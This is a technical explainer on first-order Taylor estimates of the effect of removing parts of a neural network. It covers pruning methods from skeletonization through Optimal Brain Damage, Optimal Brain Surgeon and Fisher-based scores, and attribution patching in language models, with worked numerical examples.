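# First-order Taylor approximations in neural network pruning and attribution

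## Estimating the effect of removing a part from its gradient

A first-order Taylor approximation replaces a function near a point with its tangent line at that point. Neural network researchers use it to estimate how much a single part of a network matters, such as a weight, a unit, an input pixel or an internal signal. Removing the part and running the network again measures this directly, but repeating that for millions or billions of parts takes too much computation. The slope of the tangent line comes from the same calculation used to train networks.

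Pruning and attribution both rely on this approximation. Pruning means deleting parts of a network to make it smaller and faster, which requires knowing which parts the network can best do without. Attribution means dividing the credit for an output among the inputs or internal parts that produced it. Mozer and Smolensky used the approximation as early as 1988, in *Skeletonization*, to trim units from very small networks. Cheng, Zhang and Shi (2023), in *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning*, call it the most common way to measure the change in loss that pruning causes.

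### Networks, losses and gradients

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of pixels, passes them through layers of simple operations, and outputs other numbers, often one score for each possible answer. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and usually applies a nonlinear function to the result. The multipliers in those sums are the *weights*, which stay fixed after training. The intermediate results are called *activations* and change with the input.

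The *loss* measures how wrong the output is, given the right answer, and is usually averaged over many examples. An output score, such as the score for "dog", can be computed without the right answer. Both are single numbers that depend on many weights, activations and inputs. The *gradient* of either one lists, for each of these quantities, the rate at which the loss or score changes when that quantity changes slightly and the others stay fixed.

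*Backpropagation* computes the gradient by running the network forward, storing the intermediate values, then working backward from the loss and multiplying local derivatives using the chain rule. For example, a network might have input x = 2, a single weight w = 0.25, activation a = wx = 0.5, and loss L(a) = 3a + a². The derivative of L with respect to a is then 3 + 2a = 4. With respect to w it is 4 × 2 = 8, and with respect to x it is 4 × 0.25 = 1.

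Training needs only the derivative for the weight, but the same software also computes the others, which attribution uses. Koenen and Wright (2023) explain in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* that gradient-based attribution applies the standard gradient routine to a chosen output and its input variables, whereas training applies it to the loss and the parameters.

### Removal and its exact effect

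*Ablation* means removing a part by setting it to a replacement value. That value is the *baseline*, and the *displacement* d is the baseline minus the present value. The *exact effect* is what happens to the loss or the output score when someone makes the replacement and runs the network again:

exact effect = f(a + d) − f(a)

From here on, an effect is the value after the change minus the value before it, so a positive effect on the loss means that removal made the network worse. Pruning papers call the measured effect on the loss the *oracle*. In *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) obtained theirs by removing each part in turn and recording the change in loss.

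For a weight, zero is the natural baseline because a connection with weight zero carries no signal. The choice is less clear for inputs and activations. Setting a pixel to zero may only make it black, which is still a pixel value, and an activation of zero may be a value that the rest of the network never receives in normal use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists the usual baselines for inputs as the all-zeros vector, the average over the data, a sample from the training set, or a purpose-made input such as a blurred copy of the image.

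The choice of baseline changes the exact effect of removing a part, before any approximation is made. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares the usual baselines for internal components of language models (zero, the mean, a value from another input) with the replacement that does the least damage. The usual baselines typically did many times as much damage as that replacement. Two researchers who measure the effect exactly, by rerunning the network, can therefore still disagree about how much a component matters if they use different baselines.

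### The Taylor expansion

For a smooth function f at the present values a, Taylor's theorem gives

f(a + d) = f(a) + ∇f(a)·d + ½ dᵀHd + higher-order terms

Here ∇f(a) is the gradient at a, and the dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the displacement and adding the products. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the gradient changes from point to point. The higher-order terms contain third and higher powers of the displacement.

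Subtract f(a) from both sides and the left side is the exact effect. The *first-order estimate* keeps ∇f(a)·d and throws the rest away. What it throws away is the *remainder*, the exact effect minus the estimate:

remainder = ½ dᵀHd + higher-order terms

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error this way for activations inside language models. When only one number changes, the remainder can also be written in Lagrange's form as ½ f″(ξ)d², where f″ is the second derivative, d is the displacement, and ξ is some point between the old value and the new one. If f is a straight line between those values, the remainder is zero and the estimate is exact. If f″ is constant, doubling d doubles the gradient term but quadruples the remainder.

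A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but removing a part changes it by its whole value. Koenen and Wright warn that the linear formula fits a highly nonlinear function only in a small neighbourhood of the starting point. Mozer and Smolensky put a multiplier on each unit's output and wrote the derivative as a limit as the multiplier approaches its normal value of 1. They then explicitly assumed that the equality still held roughly when the multiplier reached 0. In 2016, Molchanov and colleagues wrote out the Lagrange remainder but neglected it, mostly because it takes a lot of computation. They also expected it to be small in networks built from ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

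With a baseline of zero, the displacement is minus the present value. *DADP* (2026), a paper on pruning, spells the step out for a weight: 0 − w = −w. The first-order estimate is then

−∇f(a)·a

or minus the gradient times the value. Attribution papers mostly count the other way round. Sarpong and Commey, for example, subtract the baseline output from the present output, which gives the contribution of the features as they stand, and the minus sign disappears. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a first-order approximation of how the output would change if the input were zero. Strictly, the product approximates how much output would be lost, and the change is its negative.

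### A worked example

For the small network from earlier, with L(a) = 3a + a² and a = 0.5, the loss is now 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. Removing the activation sets a to 0 and the loss to 0, so the exact effect is −1.75. The gradient is 4 and the displacement is −0.5, so the first-order estimate is −2.0. The second derivative is 2 everywhere, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × (−0.5)² = 0.25. Adding this term to the estimate gives −1.75, which is exact because L has no powers of a above the second.

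The estimate overshot the exact effect by a seventh. If the activation had been 2, the exact effect would have been −10 and the estimate −14, an overshoot of 40%. The estimate is more accurate when the baseline is closer to the activation. For example, moving the activation from 0.5 to 0.4 has an exact effect of −0.39 and an estimated effect of −0.40.

Removing the weight gives −8 × 0.25 = −2.0, and removing the input gives −1 × 2 = −2.0. All three estimates agree because each removal sets a to zero. But their sum is −6, and removing these parts cannot lower the loss by more than 1.75. The three parts lie on one path, so the sum counts the same effect three times. Nanda's *Attribution Patching* gives a similar rule for language models, where estimates can be added across components in the same layer, but not across a component in layer 7 and another in layer 8 that may depend on it.

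Removing a part a little at a time tests how close to linear a network's output is between the part's current value and zero. If the function is linear, removing a tenth of the value should produce a tenth of the estimated effect. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, using eight worked solutions to school mathematics problems. The experimenters shrank the model's internal vector for one token at one layer by varying fractions and measured the drop in the log-probability of the answer. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the linear prediction. This result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin because the test used only eight solutions and covered only the quarter of positions with the largest effects, and a median does not show how large the worst deviations were.

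### What the shortcut saves

Measuring the exact effect of removing each of n parts takes n extra runs of the network, each with one part missing. Over a training set of p examples, Mozer and Smolensky noted, the total grows as n times p. Their networks had a few dozen units at most. *Optimal Brain Damage*, by Le Cun, Denker and Solla, rejected one-by-one deletion as too laborious for a digit-reading network with about 2,600 parameters. VGG-16, the image classifier that Molchanov and colleagues pruned in 2016, has 4,224 feature maps (the output grids of its individual filters), and the oracle needs an evaluation on the training data for each.

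Measuring every effect exactly takes far more computation in language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations when Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, processes one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Each exact effect takes a separate forward pass, so measuring all of them for that prompt would take 2.7 billion passes.

One backward pass gives the gradient for all the parts at once. The naive method, finite differences, changes each of the n quantities separately, reruns the function, and compares the results, which takes n + 1 evaluations. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of Yurii Nesterov's work, contrasts this with the *cheap gradient principle*, under which the whole gradient takes as much computation as the function, up to a constant factor, and avoids the error that finite differences introduce.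 The constant does not depend on n. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts it below 6 and typically between 2 and 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) says it is often about 4 to 5. The drawback is memory use, because the backward pass needs the intermediate values from the forward pass, which the computer must either store or recompute, as *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) explains.

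Once the gradient has been computed, each estimate takes one multiplication per number in the part, plus a sum. If the baseline is zero, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough. For language models, the replacement usually comes from a second prompt, which adds a forward pass. *Activation patching* replaces an internal activation with its value from another input and reruns the model. *Attribution patching* is the first-order estimate of the effect of that replacement.

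Nanda compares the two methods on GPT-2 XL, a language model with 48 layers of 25 attention heads (components that move information between tokens). On a prompt of 100 tokens, patching every head at every position takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four, counting a backward pass as roughly two, which makes it about 30,000 times faster. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a sensible experimenter would patch large pieces first and subdivide only those that mattered. Kramár and colleagues use the estimate to rank all the components and then measure the top ones exactly.

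### What different uses measure

The same formula turns up in work with quite different aims.

| Use | Part removed | Quantity measured | Measured over | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozer and Smolensky, 1988 | Unit | Loss | Training examples | Kept |
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | Feature map | Loss | Training examples | Dropped |
| Shrikumar and colleagues | Input feature | Output score | One example | Kept |
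| Nanda | Activation | Score computed from the output | One pair of prompts | Kept |
| Kramár and colleagues | Activation | Score computed from the output | Many pairs of prompts | Dropped |

In the worked example, removing the activation lowers the loss. Pruning by the signed estimate would delete that activation first, because the network does better without it, while pruning by the absolute value would rank it by the size of the change and might keep it. Molchanov and colleagues tried both in 2016 and got better accuracy from absolute values. Kramár and colleagues drop the sign for a different reason. They take absolute values before averaging over prompts so that a component's positive effects on some prompts don't cancel its negative effects on others.

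"Saliency" means the effect of deletion in pruning, but it usually means sensitivity in attribution. Le Cun and colleagues define a parameter's saliency as the change in the objective function (the loss) caused by deleting it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) approximate the score for a class by a linear function around one image. They take the absolute value of each pixel's derivative as its saliency, without multiplying it by a change in the pixel's value. For colour images, they use the largest value across the three channels. The resulting saliency map shows where a small change to a pixel would affect the score most.

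The two senses of salience can rank the same features in opposite orders. Suppose one input feature has the value 0.01 and a derivative of 10, and another has the value 5 and a derivative of 1. The first is ten times as salient by sensitivity. But the first-order estimate of the change in score from setting a feature to zero is −0.1 for the first and −5 for the second.

The two senses are also not confined to separate fields. *DADP* derives the usual product of gradient and value for deleting a weight, but then divides by the size of the weight, which leaves only the size of the gradient, a measure of sensitivity. A tiny weight and a large one with equal gradients therefore get the same score, although deleting the large one has a bigger estimated first-order effect on the loss.

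## Scoring units for removal with a gate derivative

The cheapest guide to a unit's importance is the size of its outgoing weights. Mozer and Smolensky gave several reasons not to trust it. The effects of large weights can cancel out. The units that receive the signal may already be near the limit of their range, where extra input hardly moves them, or they may have only weak outgoing connections themselves. And a unit whose output is almost constant does a job that a fixed bias could do instead. What they wanted was the change in the network's error on the training set when the unit is missing, which they called the unit's *relevance*, ρ:

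ρ = error without the unit − error with the unit

This is the exact effect of removing the unit.

### From a gate to a gradient

The multiplier that Mozer and Smolensky put on each unit's output works as a gate, written α. If unit i has output oᵢ and a connection of weight wⱼᵢ to unit j, then unit j receives wⱼᵢαᵢoᵢ along that connection. A gate of 1 leaves the unit as it is, and a gate of 0 removes it. In these terms

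ρᵢ = E(αᵢ = 0) − E(αᵢ = 1)

where E is the error. The derivative of E at αᵢ = 1 is the limit of

[E(αᵢ = γ) − E(αᵢ = 1)] / (γ − 1)

as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0 the denominator is −1, so treating the ratio as unchanged there gives the estimated relevance:

ρ̂ᵢ = −∂E/∂αᵢ, taken at αᵢ = 1

Nobody has to build the gate, since it never leaves the value 1. The chain rule removes it from the formula altogether. Call the signal that leaves the gate hᵢ = αᵢoᵢ. On one training example p, the gate affects the error only through this signal, so

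∂Eₚ/∂αᵢ = (∂Eₚ/∂hᵢ) × (∂hᵢ/∂αᵢ) = (∂Eₚ/∂hᵢ) × oᵢ

With the gate at 1, hᵢ and oᵢ are the same number. Summing over the training examples gives

ρ̂ᵢ = −Σₚ oᵢ × ∂Eₚ/∂oᵢ

or minus the activation times its gradient, which is the first-order estimate with a baseline of zero.

Mozer and Smolensky pointed out that a gate could also be placed on a single connection, and that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a very similar procedure for connections. The derivative for a connection's gate is the weight times the weight's gradient. Summing these products over all of a unit's outgoing connections gives the derivative for the unit's gate.

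The derivation also applies to Transformers, the much newer architecture behind current language models. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) puts a gate on each attention head and derives a score equal to the head's output multiplied by its gradient. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) combines this score with a second measure, because heads that attend to quite different things can get similar scores if their outputs are comparable. Both papers take the absolute value on each example before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do, and Michel and colleagues found this crucial. In the 1988 method, opposite signs cancel, which fits its definition of relevance as a change in the total error.

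### Train, score, remove, repeat

Mozer and Smolensky trained a network until every output came within a set margin of its target. They then computed ρ̂ for each unit, deleted the unit with the lowest value, and resumed training. They fixed the number of deletions in advance. The procedure uses only the order of the scores, though they suggested that a sharp rise in the lowest remaining score might be a sign that further trimming would seriously damage the network.

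In practice the derivative fluctuated strongly during training, so a reading from a single moment could put a useful unit at the bottom of the list. They got better results from a running average:

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest reading

Each update shrinks the weight of earlier readings by a fifth. After three updates a reading has about half its original weight, and after ten it has about a tenth.

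### Why the error function matters

Mozer and Smolensky trained their networks to minimise squared error, the sum of (t − o)² over all outputs, where t is the target and o the output. They scored the units with absolute error, the sum of |t − o|, because squared error gives poor estimates once the outputs are close to their targets. This required a separate backward pass.

Suppose an output has a target of 1 and a current value of 0.95, all of which comes from one unit, so that o = 0.95α. Removing the unit raises the absolute error from 0.05 to 1, so the exact effect is 0.95. The slope of |1 − 0.95α| is −0.95 from α = 1 to α = 0, so the estimate is also 0.95. With squared error, the exact effect is 1 − 0.0025 = 0.9975, but the derivative of (1 − 0.95α)² at α = 1 is −2 × 0.05 × 0.95, which gives an estimate of 0.095, less than a tenth of the true value. This estimate shrinks further as the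 network learns the example better. If further training brings the output to 0.99, the estimate falls to about 0.02 while the exact effect rises to 0.9999.

The derivative of squared error contains the factor (t − o), which shrinks to zero as the output approaches its target. The derivative of absolute error with respect to the output stays at +1 or −1 until the output reaches the target. Even with absolute error, the estimate is not exact in a real network, because the units between the gate and the output are also nonlinear.

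Some modern error functions have the same defect in a more extreme form. An obvious measure of the damage from pruning a language model is the KL divergence between the original and pruned models' next-token probabilities. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) includes a proof that the gradient of this divergence is exactly zero at the unpruned model. The divergence is at its minimum there, so the first-order estimate is zero for every part, and any ranking has to come from second derivatives.

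Mozer and Smolensky demonstrated the problem with squared error on a task with one rule and one exception. A network with four binary inputs, A to D, had to switch its output on when A and B were both on or when all four inputs were off. With two hidden units, training produced one unit for the rule and one for the exception. The rule unit accounts for 15 of the 16 possible inputs, so it should rank first. Averaged over 100 runs, its estimated relevance with absolute error was 1.49, compared with 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, the values were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit first.

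The network always learned the exception last. At scoring, its output for the exception was still further from the target than its outputs for the other fifteen cases, so the exception had a larger (t − o) factor and dominated the sum over examples. In effect, squared error weights each example by how badly the network still does on it. Pruning this network by the squared-error score would remove the unit that handles nearly every case.

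### A wrong size and a right ranking

In another small test, they compared the estimate with the exact relevance. The network had four inputs, one hidden unit and one output, and was trained on ten examples. Input A matched the output perfectly, so the network needed no other input, but B and C were also partly correlated with the output. They averaged the results over 100 runs.

| | A | B | C | D |
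|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the output | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Weight to the hidden unit | 3.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | −0.01 |
| Exact relevance | 5.36 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Estimated relevance | 0.46 | −0.03 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

The exact relevance of B is close to zero, even though the weights, which follow the correlations, make it look more than a third as important as A. The estimate for B is also close to zero. The estimate for A, 0.46, is less than a tenth of the exact value, so it is useless for predicting how much the error will rise, but it is still a good reason to keep A and remove another unit.

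A ranking can still be correct despite such a large error in size because much of the error is common to all the candidates. All four inputs here act through the same hidden unit and the same output unit. If those units are near the limits of their range, their slopes are small, and on any one example they shrink the gradients of all four inputs by the same factor. Units in different parts of a larger network share less of their downstream path, so large errors are more likely to change their ranking.

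Mozer and Smolensky called the two relevance profiles qualitatively identical, which slightly overstates the match. The order of the three unimportant inputs changes. B comes second by exact relevance but last by the estimate, so the procedure would delete it first. This is probably because the hidden unit is further from its limits on examples where B disagrees with A, so the gradients are larger and those few examples get too much weight. The error is harmless in this network because B is almost irrelevant.

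The most convincing of the 1988 results is the train problem. Each of a set of drawn trains has seven features, and the task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. Either of two pairs of features is enough: a long car with a triangular load, or an open car with white wheels. An ordinary network uses nearly all the inputs, because six of the seven features are partly correlated with the answer. Mozer and Smolensky trimmed the inputs from seven to two and were left with a correct pair in all 100 runs. Random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time, since 2 of the 21 possible pairs are correct. Other trimming procedures they tried succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs.

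They also used trimming to help networks learn. On a task where two inputs select which of four others to copy to the output, networks with four hidden units failed to learn in 17% of runs, while networks that started with eight hidden units and shrank to four never failed. On a second task, which paired random inputs with random outputs, networks that shrank from six hidden units to two failed in 8.3% of runs, against 17% for networks that had two from the start. These results are weaker evidence about the estimate, because the comparison was with small networks trained from scratch. The benefit may have come from starting large, regardless of which units were then removed.

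### Tests against weight size

Segee and Carter (1991), in *Fault Tolerance of Pruned Multilayer Networks*, tried the method on networks that learned to compute a sine wave. They deleted the least relevant unit after every 500 passes through the training data, and afterwards set each remaining weight to zero in turn to measure the damage. The method's estimate correlated well with a unit's true relevance, but the size of the weights attached to the unit predicted relevance about as well and needed no extra backward pass. Segee and Carter agreed with Mozer and Smolensky that an irrelevant unit could have large weights, but this did not seem to happen in practice. In their textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) add that the variance of a unit's incoming weights also predicted relevance well in these experiments.

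Segee and Carter had expected a trimmed network to be more fragile because it has fewer parts to share the work. They plotted a trimmed network with 62 weights and an untrimmed one with 180, and losing one weight did about the same damage in both. In either network, losing a single important weight could add an error as large as the sine wave. Trimming had mainly removed small weights that contributed little.

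The gate derivative did worse in a larger comparison. In *Evaluating Pruning Methods*, Thimm and Fiesler (1995) ran about 20,000 simulations on nine data sets with five rules for removing connections. Their networks had no hidden layers and took products of the inputs as additional inputs. The gate derivative often left networks at least twice as large as those left by removing the smallest weights, though average performance on new data was comparable. In a longer report two years later, *Pruning of Neural Networks*, Thimm and Fiesler called the method "surprisingly worse". The comparison may have slightly favored removing the smallest weights. When they used that rule, they added the removed connection's average contribution to the receiving unit's bias, which amounts to replacing the signal with its mean instead of zero, but they describe no such correction for the gate derivative.

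Weight size does much worse in a recent test on a far larger network. In *Recovering Aggressively Pruned Vision-Language-Action Models with Offline Hidden-State Distillation*, Kim, Choi and Lee (2026) pruned a model that controls a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. They removed 45% of its language component, choosing attention heads and internal channels by weight times gradient. The model completed 93.2% of simulated tasks before pruning and 54.4% afterwards. It completed none when they chose by weight size or at random.

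The same experiment compared two error functions. The 54.4% came from the gradient of the robot's movement error, which for this model is an absolute error. The gradient of the older text-prediction loss, which the robot no longer uses to act, gave 50.2%. After retraining, both versions reached 90.0%, and the version pruned by weight size reached 90.5%. Retraining can therefore hide most of the difference between a good pruning score and a bad one, at least on familiar tasks. On altered versions of the tasks, the retrained models still differed, with 63.4% for the movement-error gradient and 58.6% for weight size.

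### Tests against exact removal

Matching the exact effect of each removal more closely does not guarantee better pruning. Michel and colleagues ordered the attention heads of a translation model and a sentence-classification model both by the gate derivative and by the measured change in performance when each head was removed alone. The gate derivative was faster and gave better results. With it, they removed 20% of the heads from one model and 40% from the other with no noticeable loss in performance. But the two orderings differed in more than the approximation, because the exact one used the change in the final performance score, while the gate derivative used absolute changes in the loss on each example, which may be a finer measure.

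Sharma, Wolfe and Raj (2017), in *The Incredible Shrinking Neural Network*, reached the opposite result with small networks and no retraining. When they ranked all the units once and deleted them in that order, performance fell immediately, even if the ranking used the exact effect of removing each unit, because each deletion changed how much the remaining units mattered. When they re-ranked the units by exact effect after every deletion, they could remove almost 60% of the units from a one-layer digit classifier without major loss. The first-order estimate did considerably worse. They also plotted the error as they varied the gates of individual units from 0 to 10 in small steps, and concluded that the curves were too complex for a straight line or a parabola to approximate.

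Their plots for a two-layer network qualify that conclusion. The first-order estimate accurately predicted the change in error for the units it selected, but it missed other units that would have been safer to remove. Sharma and colleagues also computed their estimates from squared error, in networks that already classified at least 99.8% of the test digits correctly. Mozer and Smolensky had found the squared-error gradient unreliable under those conditions and replaced it.

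## Pruning a trained network whose average gradient is near zero

If training ends at a minimum of the average loss, the gradient is zero for every weight, because any remaining slope would lead to a lower loss nearby. The first-order estimate of the change in loss from deleting a weight w with gradient g is −gw, so it is also zero for every weight. The estimate for a whole unit is the sum of the estimates for its outgoing connections, so it is zero too, even though deleting some of these weights and units would raise the loss a great deal.

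A model with one weight shows the problem. It predicts that a biased coin lands heads with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), and its loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The coin lands heads three times in four, and training gives w = 1.10, which predicts heads with probability 0.75. The gradient is −0.25 on every head and +0.75 on every tail, so the average is 0.75 × (−0.25) + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0. The first-order estimate for deleting the weight is therefore zero. But deleting it changes the prediction to 0.5 and raises the average loss from 0.562 to 0.693, an exact effect of 0.131.

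Researchers have dealt with the near-zero average gradient in two ways. Some use the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Others keep the first-order term but take its absolute value or square on each example before averaging, so that positive and negative values can't cancel.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Le Cun and colleagues wrote the change in loss from changing each weight i by dᵢ as

change in loss = Σ gᵢdᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢdᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ + higher-order terms

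where the h's are entries of the Hessian and the third sum runs over pairs of different weights. They then made three assumptions. The *extremal* assumption is that training has reached a local minimum, which removes the first sum. The *diagonal* assumption is that the effect of deleting several weights is the sum of their separate effects, which removes the third. The *quadratic* assumption is that the loss is close to a quadratic function, which removes the higher-order terms. Deleting a weight w means d = −w, so its saliency is

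½ h w²

For the coin, h is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 and the saliency is 0.113. This is fairly close to the exact effect of 0.131, and the gap comes from the quadratic assumption.

A small weight can have a high saliency if the loss curves sharply around it. For example, a weight of 0.1 with h = 100 has a saliency of 0.5, ten times that of a weight of 1 with h = 0.1.

Le Cun and colleagues treated the Hessian as diagonal out of necessity, because the full Hessian of their digit-reading network had about 6.5 million entries, too many to compute comfortably at the time. A backward pass much like ordinary backpropagation computes the diagonal with about as much work as a gradient. No diagonal entry can be negative at a true minimum. Le Cun and colleagues also describe simplifying the backward pass by dropping one term, which guarantees non-negative estimates even when training has not quite converged.

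Their procedure is to train the network, compute the saliencies, delete some of the weights with the lowest saliency, and retrain. Deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting the smallest weights, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same plot. By retraining after deletion, they removed about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters with almost no change in performance on the training or test set.

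### Optimal Brain Surgeon

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the extremal and quadratic assumptions but dropped the diagonal one. They also let the other weights move to make up for the deletion. The task is then to find the changes d that minimise ½ dᵀHd, subject to the condition that weight q ends at zero (d_q = −w_q). Solving this with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for minimising under a constraint, gives the saliency and the best change to all the weights:

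saliency of weight q = ½ w_q² / [H⁻¹]_qq

d = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) × column q of H⁻¹

H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. If the Hessian is diagonal, [H⁻¹]_qq is 1/h_qq, the saliency reduces to ½h_qq w_q², and the other weights do not change.

Suppose three weights all equal 1. Weights 1 and 2 have nearly the same effect, with h₁₁ = h₂₂ = 1 and h₁₂ = 0.9. Weight 3 does not interact with them and has h₃₃ = 0.5. Optimal Brain Damage gives saliencies of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so it deletes weight 3. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives 0.095, 0.095 and 0.25, so it deletes weight 1 or 2. If it deletes weight 1, it raises weight 2 from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the deleted weight's effect.

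The saliency in Optimal Brain Damage therefore estimates how much deleting a weight changes the loss if the other weights stay fixed, while the one in Optimal Brain Surgeon estimates the increase that remains after the other weights are optimally adjusted. The Optimal Brain Surgeon estimate is more relevant to someone who plans to retrain anyway.

Hassibi and Stork tested the methods on a nine-weight network that had learned exclusive-or, where the output is on if exactly one of two inputs is on. Deleting the smallest weight, or the one with the lowest Optimal Brain Damage saliency, left a network that could not solve the problem even after more training. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight, adjusted the rest, and kept the error at zero. From other starting points the simpler methods sometimes deleted the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon always did. On three benchmark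 problems built from logical rules, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with no loss of accuracy. Hassibi and Stork were surprised to find large off-diagonal entries in the Hessian of every problem they examined.

The drawback is the size of the Hessian, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Its inverse can be built in a single pass through the data, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of examples times the square of the number of weights.

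### Absolute values on each example

Molchanov and colleagues went back to the first-order term in their 2016 work on feature maps. For each example, they multiplied each activation in a map by its gradient, averaged these products over the positions in the map, and took the absolute value. They then averaged these absolute values over examples.

Suppose a feature map scores +2 on one example and −2 on another. The signed mean is 0, the same as for a map that scores 0 on both and does nothing. The mean absolute value is 2 for the first map and 0 for the second. The absolute value must be taken before averaging, because taking it afterward would give 0 for both maps.

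This score measures how strongly the loss on individual examples depends on a map. It no longer estimates the change in the average loss. To first order, removing the map with scores of +2 and −2 does not change the average loss, because the loss rises on one example by as much as it falls on the other. Using the score to predict the damage from removing a map therefore requires a further argument.

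Molchanov and colleagues argued from statistics. Call the product of activation and gradient y. Its mean goes to zero as training converges, but its spread does not, and they gave the mean absolute value as

mean of |y| = σ√(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ

where σ is the standard deviation of y. They concluded that their score is proportional to the variance, which they had found to be informative for pruning.

The formula describes the *half-normal distribution*, so it requires y to be normally distributed with mean zero. The derivation assumes only that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution, which does not make y normal. It also calls σ the variance, when σ is the standard deviation. That mistake doesn't affect the ranking, because variance and standard deviation put maps in the same order, but non-normal scores can change it. A map that scores +2 or −2 equally often has a standard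 deviation of 2 and a mean absolute value of 2. Another that scores 0 on 96% of examples and +10 or −10 equally often on the rest also has a standard deviation of 2, but its mean absolute value is only 0.4. Pruning by absolute score would remove the second map before the first, although their variances are equal.

Experimental evidence also supports ignoring the sign. Molchanov and colleagues deleted VGG-16's feature maps in order of their exact effects, without retraining or measuring again, and got better accuracy when they ranked the effects by absolute value than by signed value. They attributed the signed order's worse result to instability that builds up from many large changes.

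### Squares of weights and groups of weights

Three years later, Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019), in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*, defined the importance of a part as the squared change in loss when it is removed. The first-order estimate for a single weight is then (gw)². For a filter, the set of weights that produces one feature map, they considered two versions:

group score = (Σ gw)²

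sum of squares = Σ (gw)²

If a filter has two weights whose products with their gradients are +3 and −3, its group score is 0 and its sum of squares is 18. The group score is the square of the proper first-order estimate for removing the whole filter. But for large groups, it had very little correlation with the exact effect of removal, which Molchanov and colleagues attributed to gradients averaging out near convergence. They therefore scored each filter by the sum of squares.

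The group score did work well when it was measured after *batch normalisation*. This step, found in many image networks, rescales each feature map to a standard mean and spread over the current batch of examples, then applies a learned scale and shift. Putting a gate on a feature map gives the group score directly. In ResNet-18, a small image classifier, gates placed after batch normalisation gave a rank correlation of 0.955 with exact removal in the affected layers, compared with 0.275 for gates placed just before it.

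The likely reason is that batch normalisation undoes any change of scale. Multiplying a feature map by a gate of 0.9 or 0.5 just before batch normalisation does not change the output, so the gate's derivative is essentially zero however much the map matters. Only a gate of exactly 0 has an effect. Scaling all the weights of the preceding filter together also leaves the output unchanged, so the same argument applies to them. A gate after batch normalisation avoids the problem, and its score combines just two parameters, the learned scale and shift.

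### Why squared gradients measure curvature

Molchanov and colleagues also linked the squared score to *Fisher information*, a measure of how strongly a model's predicted probabilities depend on a parameter. This link explains why a first-order quantity can be used in place of a second-order one.

Let q be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer on one example, so that the loss is −log q. Writing q′ and q″ for the first and second derivatives with respect to one weight,

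gradient = −q′/q

second derivative = (q′/q)² − q″/q

The first part of the second derivative is the gradient squared. The other part, q″/q, disappears on average if each answer turns up exactly as often as the model predicts. Averaging then means multiplying q″/q by q for each possible answer and adding up, which leaves the sum of q″ over all the answers. Probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weight is, so this sum is zero. The average second derivative h is therefore the average squared gradient, and

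½ h w² ≈ ½ × average of (gw)²

The left side is Optimal Brain Damage's saliency, and the right side is half the average squared first-order term. The factor of two does not affect the ranking. In the coin example, the average squared gradient is 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875, which equals h.

Theis, Korshunova and colleagues derived this score, including the factor of ½, in *Faster Gaze Prediction With Dense Networks and Fisher Pruning* (2018) and used it to shrink networks that predict where people look in an image. Without a penalty for computation, it pruned about as well as the absolute score from 2016. They see their derivation as a more principled reason for using almost the same quantity.

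The approximation requires the loss to be minus a log-probability, on its natural scale. Doubling the loss doubles its second derivative but quadruples the squared gradient, so the two cannot agree on every scale. The approximation also requires squaring the gradients before averaging them, as *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020) points out. The 2019 method instead squares the average gradient of each small batch. If the overall average gradient is zero and the examples are independent, this divides the expected score by the batch size, which does not change the ranking. If the average is not zero, it gives more weight to the signed first-order effect.

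The hardest condition to meet is that the model's probabilities match the real frequencies of the answers. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, argue that this is unlikely in practice, because it requires a model that can represent the true probabilities and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to learn them. High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the approximation holds. In their examples with simple classifiers, it failed for models that were at least 85% accurate and held for one that was 73% accurate.

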